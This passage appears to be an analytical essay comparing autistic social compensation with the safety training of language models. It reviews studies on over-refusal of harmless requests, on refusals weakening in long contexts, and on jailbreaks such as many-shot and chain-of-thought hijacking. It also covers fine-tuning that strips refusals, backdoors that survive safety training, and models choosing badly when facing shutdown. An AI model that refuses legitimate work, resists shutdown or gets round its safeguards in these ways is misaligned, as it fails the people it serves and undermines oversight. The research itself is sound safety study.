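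Shen then gave both copies a different kind of task, in which someone changed the approval rules for a piece of work after it had passed its checks. The model had to notice the change and repeat the checks before publishing. The penalty-trained copy did this safely in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the copy trained only on reward. When the approval message introduced the new requirements, the figures were 62.5% and 27.1%. In a task that combined changing rules with permission to use an outside supplier, the advantage shrank to 10.9 percentage points.

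These comparisons may overstate the penalty's benefit, because training on reward alone had made the other copy more likely to break rules. The model also had its rules in the instructions, so it didn't have to recognise harm by itself. Still, some of what it learned about following rules applied to tasks it had never seen. Slutzky and colleagues found poor transfer in a model that copied a safe teacher. Shen's model may have done better because it learned from the consequences of its own actions, though the models and tasks also differed.

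### Harmless requests that look harmful

A rule based on appearances should also apply in cases where it isn't appropriate. For a model, this means refusing harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B refused 14.0% of such requests in XSTest. The Gemma 2 family also failed to refuse harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. Making both errors fits a reliance on surface features better than either error would alone, because a model that was generally too lax would rarely refuse harmless requests, and an overcautious one would rarely miss harmful ones.

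The two errors don't always occur together in newer models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has a high rate of harmless replies to dangerous requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But in Anthropic's tests of malicious programming, Claude Sonnet 5 refused harmful requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also refused more harmless ones.

The most conspicuous recent refusals came from Claude Fable 5 in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks. It refused about 35% of them and flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology", according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026). Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* explains that separate classifiers monitor Fable 5 and pass flagged requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. These refusals are therefore weak evidence of what Fable 5 itself had learned. The rate also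 depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions included any such switch. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of open models, likewise warns that over-refusal varies greatly with the benchmark and with who judges the replies.

The clinical trials offer no good counterpart. Holopainen and colleagues scored an inappropriate response the same as no response, so their results can't show whether any children used what they had learned in the wrong situations.

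### Whether distance predicts failure

In both fields, taught skills generally carried over less well to situations that differed more from the training. Children who had learned about beliefs did well on new tests of the same form, but improved less, if at all, in conversation and general social behaviour. Models mostly responded safely to reworded requests, did somewhat worse in other languages, and often failed to act safely when they could use tools.

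The limited transfer in children may partly result from how researchers measured it. They design tests of a taught skill to detect that skill, whereas a general questionnaire may miss a small change. The trials also compared autistic children who had the lessons with autistic children who did not. Because no non-autistic children took similar lessons, the trials can't show whether limited transfer is related to autism or is usual when people learn a skill in a classroom.

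For most models, judging how far a situation is from the safety training is partly guesswork, because developers rarely publish their safety training data. A company may have trained its model on translated requests or tool tasks, in which case those situations were not new. Both Shen and the Slutzky team knew exactly what their models had learned from, and their results suggest opposite conclusions.

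Prediction 1 therefore holds only in a weaker form than the clinical account suggests. Learned behaviour tends to become less reliable outside the training situation, but it seldom disappears, and some training carries over well. One would expect the same pattern from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on features that happened to work in training, or from the sensitivity to detail that Slutzky and colleagues describe.

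A failure to transfer points to compensation in particular only if the model's original tendency has survived. The Llama 3.1 family comes close to showing both. Its 8B version often continued harmful openings in the tests by Bach and colleagues, and its 70B version made unsafe calls on many of the requests it had refused in chat. But these are different models, and none of these transfer studies checked whether the requests the models complied with were the ones where safety training had changed the model least.

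## Learned behaviour under strain

Unfamiliar situations are often demanding too. A party full of strangers is both new and noisy, so if someone's social rules fail there, the novelty or the noise could be the cause. Prediction 3 is only about demands, so a test of it should keep the situation the same, increase the demands, and check whether the behaviour breaks down.

### What autistic adults report

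Participants in the 2019 survey by Livingston and colleagues said compensating was harder when they were stressed or distracted, in loud or bright rooms, and in groups. A woman in her fifties wrote that the sensory environment could "wipe out 100%" of her coping energy in moments. For some, strategies that had worked for years stopped being enough after an event such as a partner's death. Shallow strategies are also harder to use when people are tired, according to the University of Bath's news release about the survey.

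Fifty-five of the 58 diagnosed participants described compensating as mentally taxing. When rating their strategies, 32 of the 57 who answered called them tiring, compared with 17 of the 59 participants who neither had a diagnosis nor identified as autistic. But 15 of the diagnosed participants called their strategies energising, and 128 of all 136 participants rated theirs as successful overall.

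Some apparent breakdowns in compensation may be decisions to stop compensating. "If I am having a bad day, all strategies go out the window," wrote a young woman with a diagnosis, who added that socialising was then no longer a priority. Many participants said they weighed the drawbacks of compensating against the benefits. Someone who stops trying may look the same to others as someone who tries and fails, but only trying and failing supports Prediction 3.

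The 2025 review by Nel and colleagues combined 28 studies, in which 2,450 people had described their camouflaging. It found that strategies falter when social cues are confusing, many people are present, the person is distressed or the effort goes on for a long time. The review gives no effect sizes because its material was interviews, written answers and texts such as blogs. It is also not fully independent of the 2019 survey, which is one of the 28 studies and is cited for much of what the review reports about overload. A 2020 paper by Livingston and colleagues, which lists breaking down under stress as a feature of shallow strategies, also reuses answers from that survey.

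Nel and colleagues' findings do not entirely fit the framework, under which simple strategies should fail first. Adopting a persona helped some people in large groups, whereas people who were overwhelmed could lack the energy to work out what others meant.

### Whether compensating causes stress

Prediction 3 depends on the claim that stress makes compensation fail. Most of the research addresses the reverse claim, that compensating causes stress, and the two are easy to confuse.

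In *The relationship between autistic camouflaging and mental health*, Hodge and Meltzoff (2026) reviewed 48 studies. Eight of the nine that measured stress found that people who camouflaged more were more stressed, and most of the reported effects were moderate. All four studies of burnout, a long-lasting exhaustion with loss of skills, also found a link with camouflaging, although the questionnaires for burnout and camouflaging may partly cover the same experiences.

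One of the studies asked people how much they were masking and measured their stress four hours later. People who masked more on average reported more stress, but masking more at a particular moment did not predict more stress later. The people who mask most may therefore have more stressful lives for other reasons, such as stigma.

In *The impact of camouflaging autistic traits on psychological and physiological stress*, Conde-Pumpido Zubizarreta, Isaksson and colleagues (2025) compared twins to rule out some of those reasons. Their 315 participants, 69 of them autistic, gave hair samples. Hair takes up the stress hormone cortisol as it grows, so each sample reflected cortisol levels over about five months. The researchers also measured stress-related symptoms on a seven-item scale. They calculated camouflaging as a person's standardised score on a questionnaire about autistic traits minus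 their standardised score for the autistic behaviour an examiner saw.

Comparing twins within a pair removes the influence of what they share, including their upbringing and some or all of their genes. Each number in the table is the change in stress associated with one extra unit of camouflaging, after adjusting for allergies and asthma. The comparisons across people also adjust for age and sex, which the twins in each pair share. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

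| Group | Cortisol (log scale), across people | Cortisol (log scale), within twin pairs | Symptoms, across people | Symptoms, within twin pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.41* | −0.24 | 1.62 | 0.07 |
| Aged 15 or over, self-reporting | 0.62* | −0.66* | 4.27* | 3.37 |
| Autistic | 0.48 | −2.54* | −0.19 | 1.50 |

A whole unit is a very large difference in camouflaging. For a more typical difference of one standard deviation (0.23), the first figure means about 10% more cortisol. Within twin pairs this link disappeared and the estimate changed sign, so the loss of statistical power doesn't seem to be the only reason. Something that twins share, such as genes or family circumstances, probably explains much of the link. The link with symptoms in the older group is harder to judge, because the estimate within pairs was nearly as large but very imprecise.

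### Whether stress makes compensation fail

Most of these studies use questionnaires about how much people camouflage, which cannot show whether the camouflaging works. The twin study's measure is more useful because it depends on what an examiner saw. If stress makes camouflaging fail, the more stressed twin should appear more autistic to the examiner than the questionnaire would suggest, and so get a lower camouflaging score. The negative cortisol results within pairs fit this prediction.

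These results are weak evidence. The result for autism comes from only 12 twin pairs, and the result in the older group was barely significant. Conde-Pumpido Zubizarreta and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Twins who camouflage successfully may suffer less bullying, or years of stress may lower cortisol instead of raising it. Cortisol was also unrelated to the stress symptoms people reported (r = −0.02).

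A direct test would give autistic people a second task during a conversation and see whether their social behaviour suffered more than that of non-autistic people. No published experiment appears to have done this with people known to compensate. *Role of Two Types of Syntactic Embedding in Belief Attribution* describes other dual-task experiments, some in which the second task disrupted autistic people more than non-autistic people and some in which it disrupted them less. The smaller disruptions came from experiments in which people repeated words aloud to block their inner speech, which autistic participants may have been using less anyway.

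*Does Ongoing Task Load Influence Prospective Remembering in Autism Spectrum Disorders?* reports an experiment on remembering to do something later while working on another task. Autistic participants found both the easier and the harder version of that other task more demanding than non-autistic participants did (p = .047), but the difference was no larger for the harder version. The experiment did not involve social behaviour, so the claim that stress makes compensation fail rests almost entirely on self-reports. These are consistent and fairly detailed, but they can't show how much worse the behaviour gets or whether non-autistic people would struggle just as much.

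### Time limits and noise in dyslexia

Dyslexia offers the closest controlled evidence, because researchers can limit reading time and measure the effect. Time pressure makes people read worse. In *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, 39 people answered 83% of comprehension questions correctly when they had 90 seconds to read a text, and 59% when they had 30. Dyslexic readers who compensate should lose even more accuracy than other readers.

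Lesaux, Pearson and Siegel, in *The effects of timed and untimed testing*, describe a 1984 experiment by Hill in which students with learning disabilities understood less than other students under a time limit but did as well without one. Extra time did not improve the other students' scores, perhaps because they had already finished. The students with learning disabilities had various kinds of disability, so they were not all compensated dyslexic readers. Parrila, Georgiou and Corkett (2007), in *University Students with a Significant History of Reading Difficulties*, studied a group closer to that definition. Of 28 university students who had struggled to learn to read, 21 now understood texts at the level expected of a university student. Livingston and Happé cite that study as evidence that such readers are slower when time is short.

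Slow word recognition may not be the whole explanation. *Examining reading comprehension text and question answering time differences* (2018) found that students with past reading difficulties took longer to answer several types of question, even after adjusting for reading speed. Extra time does not always help weaker readers. Kormos and Ratajczak found that it did not improve teenagers' scores on a test of English as a foreign language, including among those with weak first-language skills. The normal time limit may already have been long enough.

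The evidence on noise is about listening, although Livingston and Happé cite it in connection with reading. In *Direct Viewing of Dyslexics' Compensatory Strategies in Speech in Noise*, Varnet, Meunier and colleagues (2016) asked 18 dyslexic and 18 other adults to tell "da" from "ga" through white noise. Each person did this 10,000 times, and the program adjusted the noise until they were right about 79% of the time. To do this well, the dyslexic adults needed the speech to be 1.31 decibels stronger relative to the noise, or about 35% more powerful, than the other adults did. Earlier studies had found little or no difficulty in quiet.

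Eleven of the dyslexic adults did as well in the noise as the typical readers. Varnet and colleagues found that these eleven gave extra weight to a part of the sound that other listeners used less. This may have been a way of compensating, and it held up in the noise.

In these experiments, a time limit penalises a slow way of reading even if the reader is fully rested, and noise removes information that the listener needs, so neither strain has to work by using up mental energy. The dyslexia research therefore supports the prediction that compensated behaviour can fail under pressure, but it is weaker support for Livingston and Happé's explanation that compensating draws on limited general resources.

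### Long conversations and long inputs

A language model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation, so the model is no more worn out at the thousandth message than at the first. The text it has to process, called its context, does change, and starting a new conversation clears it.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the company wrote, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how often this happened or how long a conversation had to be.

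Length is also hard to separate from content in such a conversation, because the user may have spent hours leading the model towards a particular view. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, came closer to isolating length by adding different amounts and types of text to agents' tasks. With 200,000 tokens of context, Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from about 80% to about 10%, while GPT-4.1 nano's rose from about 5% to about 40%.

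Prediction 3 holds only if refusals decline faster than the model's other abilities. In the same experiments, performance on both harmless and harmful tasks could fall by more than half at 100,000 tokens, even in models that accept a million or more. Grok's refusals may have declined faster than its other abilities, but GPT-4.1 nano's refusals rose, contrary to the prediction. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may handle long inputs better.

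Models can get worse at ordinary tasks even in short conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same instructions either all at once or spread over several messages. Spreading them out lowered performance by an average of 39% across six kinds of task, none of which tested safety. A model that stops following a safety rule late in a conversation may therefore be performing worse on other tasks as well.

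Models also follow instructions less reliably when given many at once. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included only 68% of them. A safety rule in a long list might be missed in the same way, but the experiment included no safety rules or conflicting instructions.

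### Why length can weaken a safeguard

One likely mechanism is that safety instructions lose influence as the context grows. Language models combine information from earlier tokens through a process called attention, which gives each token a weight. In a single attention calculation, the weights add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is a score for how relevant token i is and the sum covers every token in view. Suppose a safety instruction has 100 tokens, each with exp(s) = 10, and every other token has exp(s) = 1. With 1,000 other tokens, the instruction gets 1,000/2,000, or half of the total weight. With 100,000 other tokens, it gets about 1%. A model can offset this by giving the instruction higher scores, so the loss isn't inevitable.

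In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-70B-Chat and GPT-3.5 drifted from their initial instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They linked this drift to falling attention to those instructions.

That explains the loss of a written instruction better than the loss of trained refusals, which are part of the model and do not get further away. But a trained refusal still depends on the model recognising that a request is harmful. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, found that a long stretch of harmless puzzle-solving before a harmful request drew attention away from the harmful words and weakened the internal signals behind refusal. Attacks based on this succeeded at least 94% of the time against four commercial reasoning models. The prompts also pressed for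 a final answer, so length may not explain all of the effect.

Long inputs can also change behaviour by giving the model examples to follow. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, filled prompts with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. The more examples there were, the more likely the model was to comply too. The relationship was roughly

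−ln p = C × n^(−α)

where p is the probability of the harmful reply, n is the number of examples, and C and α are constants. Further safety training increased C but did not reduce α. If α is 0.5 and training doubles C, four times as many examples bring p back to where it was. Training therefore made the model harder to sway without changing how it responded to additional examples, which resembles the persisting tendency in Prediction 4. However, similar curves describe how models learn harmless tasks from examples. The model is using an ordinary ability here, and the long input has not exhausted it.

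Long conversations may also simply be unfamiliar to the model. If developers train refusals mostly on short exchanges, a failure after hundreds of messages is a case of Prediction 1, regardless of the processing demands.

### Similar failures with different causes

Reminders can help test whether a model's failures come from overload. A reminder makes the context longer, so it should not help if the amount of text is the problem. Yet in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, repeating the request restored some refusals, as did the marker that Zhang and colleagues inserted into harmful replies. In both cases, the model was still able to refuse.

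A reminder might help a distracted person too, but probably not an exhausted one. Autistic adults in the surveys describe knowing what they would normally do but lacking the energy to do it. Even in people, it is uncertain whether mental effort depletes a limited resource. Livingston and colleagues' 2019 paper describes executive function this way. But when Hagger and colleagues (2016) coordinated 23 laboratories to test whether one act of self-control weakens the next, they found almost no effect. A limit on how much a person can attend to at once is a safer explanation for trouble in noisy groups, though it does not explain why someone struggles more after hours of compensating.

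That limit is the closest thing to a shared cause. Many social cues compete for a person's attention in a crowded room, much as many tokens compete for a model's in a long context. But this competition affects models whether their safety training is shallow or deep, and on harmless tasks as well as refusals. It would also affect a person who had never needed to compensate. The framework's explanation is more specific because it depends on people using general resources in place of social ones, and nothing in the research on models corresponds to this substitution.

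Prediction 3 is therefore plausible but largely untested for autistic people, and only sometimes right for models. When it is right for models, the cause is probably different from the cause in people. The length and content of a model's context, and how much of its safety training involved long conversations, are better guides to when its safeguards will fail than the comparison with a tired person.

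## Losing the behaviour through further training or a change of circumstances

A refusal that fails in a long conversation will often work again in a new one, because the model has not changed. Fine-tuning changes the model and can remove refusals after only a few updates. The clinical account has no obvious equivalent to fine-tuning. The closest is a change in a job, school or relationship that makes an autistic person's difficulties visible.

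### Six updates to Llama-2

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The model gave harmful replies to 1.5% of the test requests before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two updates to its weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. By the sixth update, the model had seen each example only a few times.

Fine-tuning changed the model's probabilities most over the first few tokens of a reply, because the loss was highest there. The loss at each token of an example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. An aligned model gives a refusal a high probability, so it gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low one. It gives later tokens a higher probability, because safety training did little to change how it continues an answer once one has begun.

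A large loss produces a large gradient, which determines how far an update moves the model. A language model computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. If p is 0.001, the loss is 6.9 and the gradient is 0.999, but if p is 0.9, both are about 0.1. The gradient on the model's weights also depends on the rest of the network, but Qi and colleagues measured it and found that it was much larger at the first few positions. The first updates therefore mainly affect the model's predictions for the opening tokens, where safety training had made its main change.

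### Protecting the first tokens

If this explanation is right, holding the opening tokens in place should preserve most refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this by multiplying each token's gradient by a weight:

w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original aligned model. At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As a token becomes more probable than it was, its weight falls, and a larger β makes it fall faster. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as probable as before, its weight is 0.48 in first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 after that.

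The table shows the percentage of harmful replies after fine-tuning with and without this protection. Before fine-tuning, no figure was above 1.8%.

| Fine-tuning examples | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, protected | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| An assistant that always obeys | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
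| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The protected models learned most of the harmless tasks about as well as the others, although Llama-2 solved 37.4% of the mathematics problems with protection and 41.7% without it. The results are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning removes refusals largely by changing how replies open. They don't show that the protected models stayed safe later in a reply, because the protection barely constrained later tokens. A protected model might have become more willing to continue a harmful answer that someone else had started.

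The method also works only if whoever runs the training uses it. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can build it in, but someone who downloads an open model can fine-tune the model without it.

### Harmless examples

The lower rows of the table contain no harmful material at all, yet the summaries and database queries weakened Llama-2's refusals. Gemma's barely changed.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects in two newer models. The researchers trained the models on up to 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They retrained all the internal numbers in some models and used LoRA on others. LoRA is a common method that needs less computation because it keeps the original numbers unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They also tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice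 general knowledge questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model and method | Harmful replies: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
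| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that refusals are far more fragile than general ability. This is doubtful for the fully retrained Llama, because after 5,000 examples it did little better than guessing on MMLU, so the training had badly damaged its general ability too. The LoRA version of Llama is better evidence, since it lost about three points on MMLU while its rate of harmful replies rose sevenfold. LoRA hardly changed either measure in Qwen.

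*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and a small Gemma 2 model, though less than harmful examples did. Similar problems had barely affected Llama-2 in the experiment by Qi and colleagues. Harmless fine-tuning can therefore weaken refusals, but nobody can yet say by how much without testing the particular model.

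A few of the supposedly harmless training examples seem to push the model in the same direction as harmful ones. They add to the rise in harmful replies, but the rise does not depend on them. When Guo and colleagues trained on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data, harmful replies still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. A more likely cause is that nearly all the examples begin by answering the request, so the model learns to begin its replies that way in general.

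### Whether the refusals are really gone

Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still recognises harm, and that fine-tuning only breaks the connection between recognising harm and refusing.

Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Starting the reply with an apology cut harmful output from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version of Llama that had received 10,000 extra safety examples. But base models with no safety training also mostly decline after such an opening, so the result doesn't show that anything from safety training survived. In another test, copying the last layer's activity from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. Hardly any processing comes after the last layer, so copying its activity was almost certain to also copy the output.

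After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful replies back down to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 safety examples were enough. This quick relearning is more telling because it suggests that something useful survived the fine-tuning, although a base model might also learn to refuse from ten examples. Training a base model on the same ten would show whether it can.

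### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a more general explanation. They argue that a fine-tuned model tends to revert to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, and they call this tendency elasticity. Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, its fit to the older datasets gets worse at different rates:

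rate for safety data ≈ k × rate for pretraining data

where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the safety data, and the relation holds only up to a constant factor. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much text, the model should lose its fit to the safety data thousands of times faster.

The theorem assumes a model trained on all three datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and usually repeats none of the earlier data, so the theorem doesn't describe the situation it is meant to explain. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues list as its main theoretical limitation.

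Their experiments are more direct. They trained Llama-2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe replies and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe replies started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The same happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, so the effect isn't limited to safety. The initial decline was also steeper in larger models, across three sizes up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

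However, training a model on unsafe replies will make it less safe whether or not it also tends to revert to its pretrained behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests a link with the gradient explanation, proposing that the examples that most contradict the aligned model's predictions trigger the reversion. If so, a model with more safety training loses its safe behaviour faster partly because harmful examples contradict its predictions more.

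Guo and colleagues' results don't fit the claim that more safety training makes refusals easier to lose. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 on an extra 256 safety examples and another on 10,000, and both then refused every test request. After further training on 100 harmless examples, the first copy gave harmful replies 85.7% of the time and the second 59.6%. In Qwen the figures were 72.4% and 67.5%. The results may differ from the claim because the later training was harmless, but more safety training clearly doesn't always make refusals easier to lose.

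### Trained behaviours that persist

Developers can't always remove bad behaviour from a model as easily as attackers remove refusals, so not all fine-tuning is easy to undo. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Hubinger and colleagues that deliberately implanted backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against attacks.

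Safety training that never includes the trigger also produces little gradient to change what the model does when the trigger appears. In a small example, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 to answer harmful requests only if they contained a trigger. It gave harmful replies to 7.6% of requests without the trigger and 90.9% with it, so anyone testing the model on ordinary requests would have noticed little. Similarly, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites research in which later fine-tuning corrected broadly misaligned models only in situations resembling a chat.

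It may also matter when the model learned the behaviour. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which behaviour learned in pretraining was harder to remove than behaviour learned later. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the pretraining data was invented documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. All the models then received the same fine-tuning and preference training. When asked to choose between two actions in situations such as an impending shutdown, the model with the extra documents chose the bad one 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model with ordinary pretraining data.

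The amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Another version used only about 500 million tokens of the documents, all at the end of pretraining, and the later fine-tuning used roughly eight times as much text. This model still chose badly only 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were spread throughout pretraining. But the later training mostly concerned other dangers, such as toxic language, so it may have done little to change these choices. Bad dispositions didn't always last either. A model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI systems ended up safer than the ordinary model after the same later training.

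Li and colleagues trained small models to pause regularly and label the preceding text as safe or unsafe. When they later fine-tuned the models on harmful data, those that had learned this habit only after pretraining soon lost it, while those that had also practised it during pretraining kept it for longer.

### Open models and current defences

The protection that pretraining provides also has limits. After harmful fine-tuning, Li and colleagues' model gave harmful replies in 79.5% of cases. The rate was 7% when the provider mixed a few safety examples into the training data and prompted the model to begin each reply with a safety label. After harmless fine-tuning, the rate was 20.75% without these two measures and 0% with them.

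In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with special defences. They used nine methods, most of which train the model further and one of which interferes with its internal activity. For each method they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth. Every model had at least one result above 0.74 on a scale of harmfulness from 0 to 1. These worst cases show what a determined attacker could achieve, not what an average user would cause by accident. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas defences tested by other researchers have lasted several hundred at best.

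Removing dangerous knowledge has proved difficult too. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), methods meant to make a model unlearn such knowledge have tended to hide it instead, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back. Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining seemed more promising, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the tamper resistance reported for one set of models trained this way came from how their internal numbers happened to be arranged.

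Two networks can behave identically and still respond differently to training. Suppose one model computes y = wx and another computes y = 100vx, with v = w/100. They give the same output for every x. But a change in v moves the output 100 times as far as an equal change in w, which also makes the gradient for v 100 times larger. One gradient step with the same learning rate therefore changes the second model's output 10,000 times as much. So the speed at which a behaviour disappears under fine-tuning does not directly measure how deeply the model has learned it.

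Few developers publish tests of this kind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the altered versions of gpt-oss did not reach OpenAI's threshold for high-risk capabilities. That limits how much harm they could do, but it doesn't mean they kept refusing harmful requests.

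### When support disappears

For an autistic person, a change of circumstances can expose an existing difficulty. Livingston and Happé use the term environmental scaffolding for surroundings that make compensation easier, such as a setting where the social rules are explicit. They compare it to learning to read Italian. Because Italian spelling is regular, few children struggle, though sensitive tests can still identify those with dyslexia. They distinguish scaffolding from environmental accommodation, in which people still behave in typically autistic ways but are in a place that values their strengths, so their difficulties do less harm.

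Such support can disappear. A child with a predictable home life has to deal with more people at school, and later at university or work. An adult may rely on a partner who acts as a "social brain", or on a job with few social demands, and lose that support when the relationship or job ends. Some participants in the 2019 survey by Livingston's team described this happening after a bereavement. According to the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, autistic symptoms "may not become fully manifest until social demands exceed limited capacities".

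This may be why some people are first diagnosed in adulthood. A late diagnosis does not mean that their autism began late or is mild. Many say they had felt different or misunderstood all their lives. In one study that Livingston and Happé cite, 53% of people first diagnosed as adults had already been in contact with a mental health clinic, where their anxiety or depression may have drawn attention away from autism.

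Late diagnosis also has other causes. Public awareness has grown and the diagnostic criteria have widened, so some of these adults may have shown clear autistic traits as children without anyone recognising them. Livingston and Happé knew of no study, even a retrospective one, of what late-diagnosed adults were like as children. Their account of lost support is plausible, but it rests mainly on what people remember.

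### Why the match is weak

Someone who loses a supportive partner still knows the social rules they knew before, so if similar support returned, they could presumably cope as well as they used to without relearning them. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights that produced a model's refusals, so starting a new conversation or changing the setting will not restore the refusals. Restoring them usually takes more training, though ten examples may be enough.

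A closer counterpart to losing support would be a provider switching off a filter or removing safety instructions without changing the model. Part of Li and colleagues' experiment resembles this, because prompting the model to begin with a safety label is an external support. But they removed the prompt together with the safety examples in the training data, so the results don't show how much the prompt contributed.

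The clinical account doesn't describe anyone unlearning their compensation or predict how quickly or easily that could happen. Prediction 3 is about strain, under which a person still has the strategy but can't use it. We also can't infer how easily a strategy could be unlearned from its being shallow. A habit of smiling at strangers is simple, but it may be very hard to drop after thirty years. A backdoor that responds to a single trigger is about as inflexible as learned behaviour can be, and some backdoors have outlasted extensive safety training.

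How quickly Llama-2 lost its refusals is therefore no evidence for or against the clinical account. Gradients better explain both that speed and why protecting a few tokens slows the loss. The clinical account is relevant only to what appears once the learned behaviour has gone. A hundred everyday examples brought back the tendency to give harmful answers in fully retrained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which should not have happened if safety training had removed it.

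## Deep compensation and deeper safety training

Researchers have tried to make refusals more robust by training models to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful reply, or to assess a request before answering it. If this gives a model something like deep compensation, Prediction 6 implies that its refusals should hold in more of the situations where ordinary safety training fails. Testing the prediction in people requires finding autistic people who understand others well by an unusual route, and researchers have barely begun to look for them.

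### Deep compensation or a resolved difficulty

Suppose a woman diagnosed with autism as a child now passes every theory of mind test and gets on easily with new colleagues. Her success in unfamiliar situations is evidence against shallow compensation, but she could either be compensating deeply or no longer have the underlying difficulty. To tell which, researchers would have to find out how she reaches her answers.

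Slow answers or unusual brain activity would suggest deep compensation, whereas coping with a second task just as well as non-autistic people do would suggest that the difficulty has resolved. Livingston and Happé also expect people who compensate to carry many of the genetic variants linked to autism, along with variants that favour good general abilities. They expect fewer of the variants linked to autism in people whose difficulty has resolved.

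None of these signs is decisive. A cautious person may answer slowly without using an unusual route. Livingston and Happé also suggest that brain activity may become less atypical as people refine their strategies, so a practised deep compensator could look just like someone who no longer has the difficulty.

In 2017, Livingston and Happé knew of no study that had examined the social understanding of children who lost their autism diagnosis after early behavioural treatment. A year later, Livingston and colleagues wrote that nobody had tested deep compensation empirically. The adolescents they labelled "deep" had done well both on a theory of mind test using animated triangles and in social interaction with an examiner, but someone with no difficulty in theory of mind would do the same.

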